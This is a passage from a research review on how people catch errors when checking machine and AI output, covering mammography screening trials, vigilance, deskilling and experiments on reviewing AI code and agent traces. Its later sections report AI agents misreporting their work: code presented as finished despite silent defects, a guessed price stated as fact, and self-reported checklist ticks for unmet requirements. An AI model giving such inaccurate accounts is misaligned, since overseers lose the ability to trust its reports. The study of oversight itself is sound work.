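Feedback also differs between the laboratory and the office. In many experiments, people find out after every image whether they were right, so they quickly learn how rare the targets are. Caruso and colleagues found that the shift towards demanding more evidence was about one standard deviation larger with such feedback than without it. They describe recent experiments on road hazards and diseased blood cells in which the shift disappeared without feedback. Someone checking an AI's work seldom learns about a miss, which suggests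 that the table overstates the effect. But radiologists don't get immediate feedback in ordinary practice either, and Evans's radiologists still missed 30%.

Without feedback, people may even shift in the opposite direction. Levari and colleagues (2018) had people look for targets such as coloured dots, threatening faces and unethical research proposals among items shown one at a time. As the targets became rarer, people began to count more borderline items as targets. A doctor who hardly ever sees a false claim might start to strike out claims that are only badly worded, which would waste time but wouldn't let more faults through.

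The searchers in Wolfe's experiment also had no machine telling them what was there. *The message matters* (Patterson and Kunar, 2024) combined rare targets with machine advice. Its 152 participants, who were not medical experts, looked for cancers that appeared in 10% of mammograms. A computer displayed written messages beside the images but did not mark the images themselves. It was right about two-thirds of the time, yet people still relied on it too much. They missed fewer cancers when the computer gave messages only for suspected cancers, in definite terms ("Cancer Present"), than when it also labelled the other images as free of cancer. An AI summary that wrongly states "no bleeding disorder" might therefore do more harm than one that doesn't mention bleeding.

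### Whether people miss more as they tire

Someone who checks hundreds of mostly correct outputs might also miss more errors as the session goes on. Psychologists call this decline a vigilance decrement. During the Second World War, radar operators detected fewer aircraft and submarines after 30 to 45 minutes into a shift. Norman Mackworth then had Royal Air Force observers watch a clock hand for two hours and report when it jumped two steps instead of the usual one. They missed more jumps after half an hour, so he recommended half-hour shifts for work that needs constant vigilance.

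*Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) cites similar limits now applied elsewhere, with breaks every 10 to 15 minutes in cervical screening and every 20 to 30 minutes in airport baggage screening. But Mackworth's observers couldn't slow the clock or look again at a jump they had missed, whereas a radiologist or a doctor can look at a page for as long as they like. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found only four earlier studies of vigilance in real work. Of two studies of radar operators, one found a decline and the other didn't. In a third study, baggage screeners who could work for up to an hour and choose their own breaks detected as many simulated threats as those who worked for 20 minutes.

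A trial in England tested whether pairs of mammogram readers would find more cancers if they worked in opposite orders. Two readers there examine each woman's mammograms, which arrive in batches. If both go through a batch in the same order and tire along the way, both will be least alert for the same women. If they work in opposite orders, at least one should be fresh for each woman. Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, randomly assigned batches to be read in the same order or in opposite orders. The trial covered 1.19 million women and 360 readers at 46 centres.

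| | Opposite orders | Same order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Women with cancer detected | 0.88% | 0.87% |
| Women called back for tests | 4.14% | 4.17% |
| Cases on which the two readers disagreed | 3.43% | 3.48% |

None of these differences was significant. Based on earlier records, the researchers had expected to find one more cancer per 2,000 women, an increase of 0.05 percentage points. The confidence interval for the difference in detection ran from −0.02 to 0.04 points, so a benefit that large is unlikely.

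This is evidence against the simple claim that tired readers miss more cancers, but it doesn't refute it. The median batch had 35 women, and at a typical 36 seconds each, many batches took little more than 20 minutes. The performance of Mackworth's observers hadn't declined by then either. In 30 of the 46 centres, the second reader could also see the first reader's decision, which could have obscured the difference between the groups.

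In the 2024 analysis, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues used the same trial's data to study longer sessions, which continued until a reader paused for at least 20 minutes. They also counted cancers that caused symptoms within three years, to estimate how many the readers had missed. They found no significant fall in the share of cancers detected over the course of 200 consecutive cases, which would take most readers more than two hours. The share of women whom readers called back fell from 4.66% to 3.24%, mostly because readers raised fewer false alarms. Readers also sped up, from an average of 74 seconds per case to 55.

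The uncertainty about missed cancers is larger than this summary suggests. For every five additional cases since the last break, the odds of detecting a cancer changed by a factor of 0.998 (confidence interval 0.994 to 1.0008). If that trend held over 200 cases, the odds would fall by about 8%, with an interval from a 21% fall to a 3% rise. A Norwegian study of 610,104 women found a significant fall of about 5% in detected cancers over the first 100 cases. The English estimate over 100 cases is about 4%, so the two results may differ less in size than in statistical significance. Both studies found a proportionally larger fall in false alarms than in detected cancers.

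Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that during a long session, somewhat as when cancer is rare, readers gradually search for less time and demand more evidence before calling a woman back. For English readers this mainly removed false alarms, perhaps because they call back many women with only slight signs of cancer. Breaks partly reversed the change. Readers called back about 5% of women at the start of a working day and 4.7% after a shorter break, so requiring more breaks could lead them to call back more healthy women. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues recommend letting readers choose how long to work without interruption.

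That freedom may also be why the readers did so well. A reader who notices that they are tired can stop, which keeps their worst hour out of the data. These readers had also each qualified for this one task and had to examine at least 5,000 cases a year. A doctor who checks AI summaries between appointments can't choose the session length and may already be tired from other work. New technology can also make sessions longer for the same number of cases. Three-dimensional mammograms take about twice as long to read as ordinary ones, according to *Measuring reader fatigue in the interpretation of screening digital breast tomosynthesis (DBT)*.

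AI could shorten the session by choosing which cases a person sees, which would also make faults less rare among them. Suppose a filter flags 2,000 of 10,000 outputs as suspicious, including 90 of the 100 faulty ones. The person now sees a fault in 4.5% of outputs. Wolfe's figures suggest a miss rate of about 21% at that frequency, so the person misses 19 faults, and the filter misses another 10. In total, 29 faults get through, compared with 30 when the person checked everything, and the person checks only a fifth as many outputs. However, the flagged outputs are likely to be harder on average, so the person may need longer for each one and miss more of the faults, and the shorter list could be as tiring as the full one.

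### Planted faults, second readers and feedback

The prevalence effect has resisted most attempts to reduce it. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which the effect persisted when people had to wait before answering, saw each image in two halves, or used an eye tracker that showed them which parts they hadn't looked at. Wolfe's group tried seven remedies. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only one helped people find more rare targets. It used short bursts in which targets were common and people learned after each image whether they had been right, but it also increased false alarms.

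Airports already do something similar. Their scanners project fictitious guns and explosives into images of real bags, and a screener who detects one learns at once that it was fictitious. This is mainly for training screeners and measuring how well each one performs. Becker and colleagues tested whether planted targets also improve detection of real ones. Students looked for a T among Ls in 250 displays, 10% of which had a T. In one version, the researchers mixed in 50 more displays that all had a T, and pointed out the T after each answer. Students then found more of the Ts in the original displays, without more false alarms.

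The benefit depended on what the researchers planted. When students looked for both T and O but every planted target was a T, they got better at finding Ts but not Os. An eye-tracking experiment suggested that this was because students first looked at letters that resembled the target they had met most often, though they didn't look at more letters than before. If this carries over to text, planting false claims in summaries would help doctors catch false claims but not omissions.

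Planting enough faults to offset the prevalence effect also takes a lot of the doctors' time. Raising the apparent fault rate from 1% to 10% would require adding about 1,000 outputs with planted faults to 10,000 real ones. If that lowered the miss rate from 30% to 16%, the doctors would catch 14 more real faults. At 24 minutes per output, checking the added outputs would take 400 hours, or about 29 hours for each additional real fault caught.

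Planted faults are more attractive as a way to measure how often checkers miss errors. With a hundred of them, an organisation could estimate a miss rate of 30% to within about 9 percentage points, which few organisations that rely on human review could otherwise do. Evans and colleagues propose auditing radiologists this way, though they found it laborious because they had to invent names and records for each case and make sure that none led to an official report. A hospital that planted a false diagnosis in a summary would likewise have to make sure that it never reached a real patient's record.

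A second reader helps most when people's misses are random. Two independent readers who each missed 30% of faults at random would together miss 9%, so 9 faults would get through instead of 30. The second reading would require another 10,000 checks. *Errors in visual search* (2024) suggests that misses are almost entirely random when targets are clearly visible, but that people miss more of the faint ones consistently. In Evans's study, at least one radiologist later found each of the cancers missed in the clinic, which suggests a second reading would have caught some of them.

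Experiments on second readers have had mixed results. Having two people search the same images together was one of the six remedies that failed for Wolfe's group, but at least one later study found that a second reader reduced the prevalence effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that inserting known targets did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image. If two doctors checking an AI summary only open its references, neither will see the bleeding disorder on page 91, even if they work independently.

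Feedback can improve or worsen detection, depending on how common it leads people to think targets are. Accurate feedback after every image mostly confirms that there was nothing to find, which makes people more reluctant to report anything. False feedback can have the opposite effect. When Schwark and colleagues falsely told people that they had missed targets, detection improved. In a mammography task that Caruso and colleagues describe, exaggerated reports of misses made people so willing to report a cancer that the usual effect reversed. Hospitals probably couldn't keep up such deception for long, because doctors would eventually notice and might then ignore accurate feedback too.

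One other change removed the prevalence effect entirely. Becker and colleagues describe an experiment in which people had to pick the item that most resembled the target, even if they thought there was no target. They often picked the real one. In an airport, this would mean suspecting something in every bag. When other researchers added a second question, whether the chosen item really was a target, the effect came back.

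It might work better for the doctor, who could pick the claim most likely to be wrong in each summary and open its page. The doctor could usually answer the second question from that page. But nobody in these experiments tried this with text, and it wouldn't catch omissions.

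## Results from screening programmes and clinics

Reader experiments show how a machine's marks can mislead people, but they don't show whether patients are better or worse off. That depends on how often the machine is wrong in ordinary use, and on how readers behave when their decisions affect patients. For mammography, researchers have clinic data going back to 1998.

### Early CAD in American clinics

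Tests of the first CAD systems looked promising, partly because the test sets contained so many cancers. *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* describes a test in which 19 radiologists read 120 mammograms, including 31 from women whose cancer was discovered only after readers had passed the mammogram as normal. With CAD, the radiologists identified the cancer in 42% of readings instead of 32%, and called back 24% of the women without cancer instead of 17%. They found one more cancer for every two additional false alarms.

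Only about 5 in 1,000 women screened have cancer. If CAD raised the detection and false-alarm rates by the same amounts in screening, it would find about 0.5 more cancers per 1,000 women (10% of 5) and cause about 70 more false alarms (7% of 995). That is about 140 additional false alarms for each additional cancer found, instead of two.

Results from clinics were similar. Fenton and colleagues followed 222,135 women at 43 facilities in three US states from 1998 to 2002. Seven of the facilities introduced CAD during that period. There, specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2% and the biopsy rate rose by a fifth. Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, which could easily be chance, and the number of cancers found per 1,000 mammograms barely changed (4.15 before, 4.20 after). The researchers estimated that CAD led radiologists to call back about 157 women for each additional cancer found. *Artificial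 Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging* counts this study among those that ended the early enthusiasm for CAD.

Only 156 of the women screened with CAD in that study had cancer, so it could have missed a real gain. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) covered far more screening, with 625,625 digital mammograms that 271 radiologists read between 2003 and 2009. The radiologists used CAD for about four-fifths of the mammograms. Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without, specificity was 91.6% with CAD and 91.4% without, and radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms either way. With CAD they found somewhat more cancers still confined to the milk ducts, some of which never become dangerous.

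The most worrying result concerns 107 radiologists who read some mammograms with CAD and some without. Their sensitivity was 83.3% with it and 89.6% without. Omission errors like those in Alberdi's experiment could explain this difference. But the mammograms were not randomly assigned, and clinics may have used CAD more for difficult cases. The radiologists also read only about 46,000 mammograms without CAD, which would include roughly 230 cancers at the study's average rate. Lehman and colleagues advise caution about this subgroup.

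Lehman and colleagues also point out that early laboratory studies measured whether the software marked known cancers on selected mammograms. A mark helps only if the radiologist acts on it. They calculate that, even on optimistic assumptions, CAD would place 2,000 to 4,000 false marks for each cancer that the radiologist would otherwise have missed. A radiologist who has dismissed 2,000 false marks will probably dismiss the next mark too, even if it is on a real cancer.

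### How the Swedish trial divided the work

Newer AI has done much better, in a randomised trial of nearly 106,000 women in southwest Sweden called MASAI. In the comparison group, two radiologists read each mammogram, and the second could see the first one's decision. In the other group, an AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer, and the score determined how many radiologists read it. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*, give the results for the first 40,000 women in the AI group:

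| AI score | Radiologists | Mammograms | Cancers found | Mammograms per cancer found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1–7 | 1 | 30,464 | 6 | about 5,000 |
| 8–9 | 1 | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2 | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

The radiologists saw the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious places, but the radiologists read the mammogram before seeing the marks, the order that had helped Kunar's students. They had instructions to call back any woman whose score was in the top 1%, unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, and they could refer difficult cases to a meeting of two radiologists.

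Lång and colleagues wanted the scores to influence the radiologists. The trial essentially used the prevalence effect to reduce false alarms among examinations with low scores and missed cancers among those with high scores. However, radiologists may overlook the few cancers with low scores.

### What the trial found

The table's detection figures come from Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, and its follow-up figures come from Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*. The numbers of cancers between screenings were calculated from the published rates.

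| | AI and one or two radiologists | Two radiologists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

With AI, radiologists found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. The trial's main outcome was the rate of cancers found between screenings, since these include the cancers that screening missed. That rate was 12% lower with AI, but the confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the difference wasn't statistically significant. The researchers had set out to show that AI would not raise the rate by more than 20%, and the result just meets that standard.

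Radiologists using AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer surfaced between screenings, which makes the gain in sensitivity hard to interpret. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those and the cancers that surfaced before the next screening. Finding a cancer that would have stayed hidden for another three years therefore raises sensitivity without reducing the number of cancers the trial counted as missed. Most of the additional 76 were probably of this kind, although chance could have hidden a larger drop in missed cancers. Earlier detection may still help these women, because most of the additional cancers were small and hadn't spread to the lymph nodes. Some might never have caused harm, and Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, notes that the trial measured neither deaths nor overdiagnosis.

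The results also come from one AI product and one centre, where the 16 mostly experienced radiologists knew which group each woman was in. Non-randomised studies elsewhere also found higher detection rates, by 17% to 18%, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. Invasive lobular cancer, which can be subtle on a mammogram, may be an exception. Radiologists in the AI group found 31 of these cancers, compared with 40 in the other group, though that difference could be due to chance.

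### How much the radiologists contributed

The trial shows that an AI with one or two radiologists can do better than two radiologists without AI. It doesn't show how much of the improvement depends on the radiologists checking the AI, because the AI didn't read alone in any group. The interim figures give some idea of what the radiologists did.

The radiologists dismissed most of the AI's flags. Of the 2,875 women with a score of 10, they called back 416, half of whom had cancer. Calling back all 2,875 would have meant calling back 7% of the women in the AI group, more than three times the actual rate. An AI working alone would use a stricter threshold, though. Suppose it had called back only the 490 women in the top 1%, at least 136 (28%) of whom had cancer. That is the same proportion as among all the women the radiologists called back, but the AI would have found far fewer cancers than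 the radiologists' 244. The interim figures can't show how many cancers the radiologists wrongly dismissed, because most of these would surface only later.

Radiologists found only six cancers among the 30,464 mammograms with low scores (1 to 7). Lång and colleagues assume that a radiologist reads 50 mammograms an hour, so reading these took about 600 hours, or 100 hours per cancer. Some of the six may have been found because the woman had reported a lump, which was the reason for a quarter of all recalls among women with scores of 1 to 9.

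One explanation for this low yield is that the scores made radiologists less careful. A rough comparison with Norway is some evidence against a large loss of care. In *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway*, researchers ran an AI with the same kind of ten-point score on old mammograms that pairs of radiologists had read without it. Of the 949 cancers the radiologists had found, 26 (2.7%) had scores of 1 to 7, compared with 6 of 244 (2.5%) in the Swedish trial. But with only six such cancers, the true Swedish share could be anywhere from about 1% to 5%.

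A better test would be to run the AI on the mammograms of the Swedish comparison group, which it never scored during the trial. Because the trial assigned women at random, both groups should include about the same number of cancers with low scores. Researchers could then see whether two radiologists who didn't know the score found more of these cancers than one radiologist who did. Lång and colleagues plan to store the trial's mammograms so they can reanalyse them with newer software.

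In the Norwegian data, people and the AI also tended to miss the same cancers. The radiologists had missed 12% of the 1,002 cancers with a score of 10, but 73% of the 252 with lower scores. Many of the missed cancers were probably invisible or hadn't yet developed. Even so, the radiologists caught far fewer of the cancers the AI missed than their overall miss rate of 24% would suggest. Improving the AI may do little to change this. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, a newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found, up from 87.1%. For cancers that surfaced between screenings, the share stayed at about 45%.

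### Comparing AI alone with AI and a reader

A trial could measure the value of the human check directly by randomly assigning women to an AI alone or to the same AI with a radiologist, with the AI's threshold set so that both groups have the same recall rate. The difference in missed cancers would be what the radiologist adds. Lång and colleagues mention legal and ethical uncertainty about letting an AI read alone, which makes such a trial difficult. Starting with the exams that the AI scores lowest would be easier, since radiologists rarely find anything in them.

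Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, avoided the problem by collecting separate verdicts on the same mammograms. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. A mammogram with a high enough AI score went to a joint meeting even if both radiologists had passed it. Researchers can work out which cancers each reader, or any combination of readers, would have flagged. Hernström and colleagues report that in this study of 55,581 women and a smaller Hungarian one, one radiologist plus AI detected 4% to 5% more cancers than two radiologists. However, people still made the final decision, and the design leaves out automation bias because a radiologist who can't see the AI's result is a second reader rather than a checker.

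Studies of old mammograms suggest that AI alone does about as well as one radiologist. With the threshold set to give equal specificity, the AI found 68.3% of the cancers in the Norwegian sample and the first reader found 68.6%. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, reports that AI clearly outperforms radiologists in reader experiments but only matches them on consecutive cases from real screening. Early CAD also looked better on test sets than it was in ordinary use. Studies of old mammograms are also biased against AI, because they count a cancer only if radiologists found it or it surfaced during follow-up. If the AI correctly flags a slower-growing cancer that meets neither condition, it is counted as a false alarm.

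If AI and one radiologist are about equally good, combining them should help as long as they don't always miss the same cancers. When the AI is much better than the person, the two together can do worse than the AI alone. Sánchez describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 doctors worked through written cases. Doctors with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, and those without it 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial used only six cases, and it didn't test checking a finished answer, because the doctors could use the model however they liked. Sánchez suggests that a mark on a mammogram is easy to check, whereas checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. That explanation fits the results, but the trial didn't test it.

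Clinicians may also fail to notice that an AI is performing badly overall. Sánchez reports that hundreds of US hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. In an evaluation of 38,455 hospital stays, the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors see alerts one patient at a time, so they can't easily judge the model's overall error rate.

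### Detection without AI after months of using it

People who check AI output may also lose some of the skill they need to do it. The main evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark possible growths on the screen during the examination. Sánchez describes a randomised trial of 685 patients in which these marks raised the share of patients found to have an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%.

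In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced the same kind of AI. The doctors found an adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before and 145 of 648 (22.4%) after, a fall of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Fortune (2025) reports that Romańczyk was surprised by the result and thought over-reliance on AI was partly responsible.

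The study compared two periods, so anything else that changed between them could have contributed to the fall. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, made this point in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), and Sánchez lists changes in the patients, seasonal variation and longer-term trends as possible causes. Changes in the patients could explain the whole fall only if adenomas were about a fifth less common in the second period. The association with AI remained when Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for other factors, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

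Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any ability. Three months is a short time for experienced specialists to forget how to recognise an adenoma. They may have got used to waiting for the marks and searched less actively without them, which a reminder or a few weeks without AI might reverse. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* is more optimistic, based on a study by Okumura and colleagues. A study would have to test doctors with the AI switched off to settle the question, because their results with AI could keep improving while their unaided detection declined.

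The Swedish mammography trial allows a rough check of whether using AI weakened radiologists' unaided reading, because the same radiologists read for both groups and rolled a die before each session to decide which. If it had, the comparison group's detection rate should have fallen over time, making AI look better than it was. Radiologists found 203 cancers among the first 40,024 women in that group and about 59 among the remaining 12,848. At the earlier rate, they would have found 65 among the later women. Chance could easily explain a gap of six cancers, but these numbers are too small to rule out a decline as large as the Polish one.

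Doctors' skill without AI matters even in a clinic that always uses it. The Swedish software failed to score 0.7% of mammograms, so radiologists had to read those without it. They also need this skill to find cancers the AI has missed. To find out whether this skill declines with AI use, hospitals could randomly assign some doctors to start using AI a year later than others, then test both groups without it. A second test after a few weeks without AI would show whether any loss was lasting.

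## Experiments with people checking AI-written text, code and agents' work

Someone checking an AI's code can run it, and someone checking a summary can read the source, so both should catch faults more easily than a radiologist who has only the image. Researchers have begun to test this by giving people work with known faults. In most of these experiments, people missed around half of the faults or more, even though they had what they needed to find them.

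### Code that passes its tests

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to each write six short Python functions with a coding agent. The agent's first version was correct in two of each person's tasks. In two others, it failed a set of supplied tests, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect, a fault that no failed test or error message reveals. Participants had the full requirements and could read the code, edit it, run it on their own inputs and question the agent. They had to pass the tests before moving on, but were warned that the tests covered only basic functionality.

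Participants readily noticed the visible failures, where a comment named the problem, but they fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). That rate varied widely between tasks.

| Task | Silent defect | Input that exposes it | Fixed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total each member's charges and refunds | Ignores refunds | A charge and an equal refund | 9 of 12 |
| Merge duplicate tags, ignoring capitals | Treats capitals as different when sorting | "HIIT" and "hiit" | 6 of 12 |
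| Order a waiting list | Keeps a member's first listed request, even if another was made earlier | An earlier request further down the list | 5 of 11 |
| Report each machine's current status | Keeps the first listed reading, even if another is newer | Two readings out of order | 4 of 12 |
| List who attended each class | Counts each member only once across all classes | One member in two classes | 3 of 12 |
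| Merge overlapping class times | Also merges classes that run back to back | A class that starts exactly when another ends | 1 of 12 |

The supplied tests can't have included the inputs in the third column, because they passed despite the defects, so running them again just produced another pass. Asking the agent to "check" the code had a similar weakness, because the request didn't point to a particular risk. One well-chosen input is enough to prove the code wrong, just as one page can prove a summary incomplete, but somebody has to think of that input. Even a sensible test can miss the defect. In the billing task, the total is correct for a cancelled charge, and only a refund reveals the fault.

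Participants went beyond running the required tests in 65 of the 71 cases, but in 23 of those their checks were only generic. They produced evidence that exposed the defect in 35 cases (49%), recognised it in 30 of those 35 (86%) and fixed it in 26 of those 30 (87%). Exposing the defect was by far the weakest of the three steps. Participants fixed two more defects by other routes, so even if they had recognised and fixed every defect they exposed, they would have fixed only 37 of 71.

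That split probably overstates how often people failed to look. The researchers based it on recorded actions, such as tests and messages to the agent, which show little of what people read silently. Someone who read the faulty line and thought it was fine would count as never having produced any evidence, even though they had looked and failed to recognize the fault.

These defects can be described as false positives, because the agent wrongly presented the code as finished. The defect in the billing task can also be described as a false negative, because the code left out the subtraction of refunds. Participants could find either kind by comparing the code with a one-page list of requirements, which is much less work than comparing a summary with a 200-page file.

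### Confidence, experience and time

Participants rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed a silent defect (79%), they gave a 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence in the first round was 4.1 when they missed the defect and 4.3 when they fixed it, so their ratings were almost no help in telling whether the defect had been fixed.

Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were somewhat more informative. Of the sixteen people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other, ten rated themselves more thorough on the one they fixed. However, they gave these ratings afterwards, and finding a defect may itself make people feel they were thorough.

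More skilled programmers fixed more of their silent defects. The six self-described beginners fixed 17%, the 23 intermediate programmers 39%, and even the seven advanced ones only 57%. The beginner and advanced groups are small, but skill probably matters here, since people need to understand the code to guess where it might fail. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the difference must be time spent fixing the defect. Time alone also seems not to be enough, since people averaged 8.7 minutes on the class-times task, where one of twelve succeeded, and 6.1 minutes on the billing task, where nine of twelve did.

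After the first three tasks, participants saw how well their solutions had actually worked. In the second round they fixed 51% of silent defects, up from 28%. They were no more likely to check, but their checks exposed the defect more often (57% of cases, up from 42%), and they recognised 19 of the 20 defects they exposed, up from 11 of 15. One participant said the results made him think there might be a trap in the questions. Practice may explain some of the gain, but learning that they had missed something probably also helped. Outside a laboratory, people rarely find out that they missed a silent defect, at least not so soon.

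Dissanayake and colleagues also suggest that a visible failure makes people more careful for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. I doubt this explanation. People fixed 39% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure in a round. If their extra caution had worn off, the rate should have fallen back to about 39%, but it fell to 9%. The 11 cases also came from just six people.

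People might do better or worse at work than in this experiment. Two-thirds of the tasks had some defect, far more than a good agent should produce, and people tend to miss more faults when faults are rare. But nothing depended on these functions, and one participant said he would check more if the stakes were higher.

### Reading an agent's record of its work

Programmers can run AI-written code to check it, but when an agent has searched the web, the user mostly has the answer and a trace, a record of the agent's steps. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) examines how people use these traces in Magentic-UI, a system whose agent operates a web browser and records each action in text and screenshots. The paper reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company.

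In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and could watch or take over the browser. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts gave the wrong amount. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three of those participants noticed, but none of them got the correct answer. The agent also assumed the family lived outside Washington state, which changes the price, and only two people noticed.

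The estimated price is a false positive, because the agent presented a guess as fact. A second task, finding all the tuna appetizers on a recipe site, produced false negatives. In most of the failed attempts, the agent never scrolled down to the appetizer section, although its heading was visible on the screen. Participants could have found both kinds of error in the screenshots or on the websites, but many looked mainly at the final result. Nine of the twelve complained that the trace was too long, repetitive or hard to follow.

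Sometimes people noticed a problem and let it pass. One participant saw that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website and said, "I'm just gonna trust it." Another saw that the agent had returned five of six recipes and thought five was probably enough. Accepting five recipes seems reasonable for someone choosing dinner, but the participant with the aquarium task failed to act on a warning sign, since the whole answer depended on the prices being right.

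### Shorter displays and a better checklist

Shorter traces should help if long ones are the problem, so in the second study the researchers made three kinds of summary by hand and asked people to judge finished answers with them. One was a flowchart of the agent's steps. Another was a short text in which clicking a phrase opened the screenshot it was based on, much like the page references in the doctor's summary. The third was a specification, a checklist of the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made.

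People correctly judged 39% of the wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the clickable text and 65% with the specification. Each display came with its own tasks, only two of which had wrong answers, so the ranking may just reflect which tasks were harder.

People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart can show a sensible plan without showing that the agent carried out one step badly. Others felt reassured because the answer came with evidence, or opened only some of the screenshots behind a claim. One participant preferred the specification because it was the only display that showed what the agent had failed to find.

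For the third study the researchers built the specification into the trace. Each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and clicking it led to highlighted passages and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the ordinary trace and four with the new display, and half of the answers were wrong. They could use the web freely and had a soft limit of five minutes per answer. (The counts below follow from the published percentages and averages.)

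| | Ordinary trace | New display |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All answers judged correctly | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer (1–7) | 5.0 | 4.7 |

The new display didn't help people catch any more wrong answers. Accuracy rose slightly because people accepted two right answers that had been rejected with the ordinary trace. With the ordinary trace, people were less confident when accepting wrong answers than right ones, but this difference disappeared with the new display.

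The study had only 12 participants, so these estimates are imprecise. The confidence interval for the time saved includes zero, and the one for the rise in confidence about missed errors only just excludes it. Many participants also used the browser to redo the task themselves, which may have made the difference in results between the two displays smaller than it would be in everyday use.

The green ticks may account for some of the extra confidence. The researchers filled in the checklist from the agent's own account, so a requirement got a tick even if the agent had wrongly reported meeting it. A reader who relied on the ticks was therefore checking the agent's claims against its own account. A product that relied on the same agent for its checklist would have this problem too.

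Participants also tended to check what was easy to verify, such as the arithmetic or whether a screenshot matched the text, and missed errors elsewhere. One said he could check particular facts but not really whether the agent's search had been complete. A checklist item such as "found all the recipes" doesn't help, because the display can't link to recipes the agent never saw.

### Doctors reviewing drafted messages

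Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care doctors 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors, according to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal*. The researchers checked whether the doctors' edits removed the errors before the replies were "sent". Epocrates reports that 13 to 15 of the 20 doctors didn't adequately deal with the errors.

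This is the worst result of any experiment described here, even though the doctors knew the subject. Replies to patients are short, so length is unlikely to explain why doctors left errors uncorrected. But the researchers measured edits, so the result can't show whether doctors didn't check the text, checked it but didn't recognise the errors, or noticed them and didn't correct them, perhaps because they seemed too minor.

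Closer checking might also use up the time the drafts are supposed to save. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that editing AI drafts may take doctors longer than writing the replies themselves, based on an analysis of 146,000 conversations between patients and doctors. If so, clinics that save time with drafts may do so partly by checking them less.

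### Radiology reports that the AI has already filled in

An AI draft can also improve people's work. Khoobi, von der Stueck and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists’ Gaze and Image*, had six trainee radiologists and two medical students report on 35 chest X-rays three times. They first wrote in their own words, then filled in an empty form, and finally corrected a form that an AI had filled in.

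The researchers compared each report with the majority view of six experts, using a scale on which 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The readers scored 0.60 with the empty form and 0.71 with the prefilled one, and their average time fell from 37 to 25 seconds per X-ray. The AI's own entries scored 0.81, so by this measure the readers would have done better if they had left every entry unchanged.

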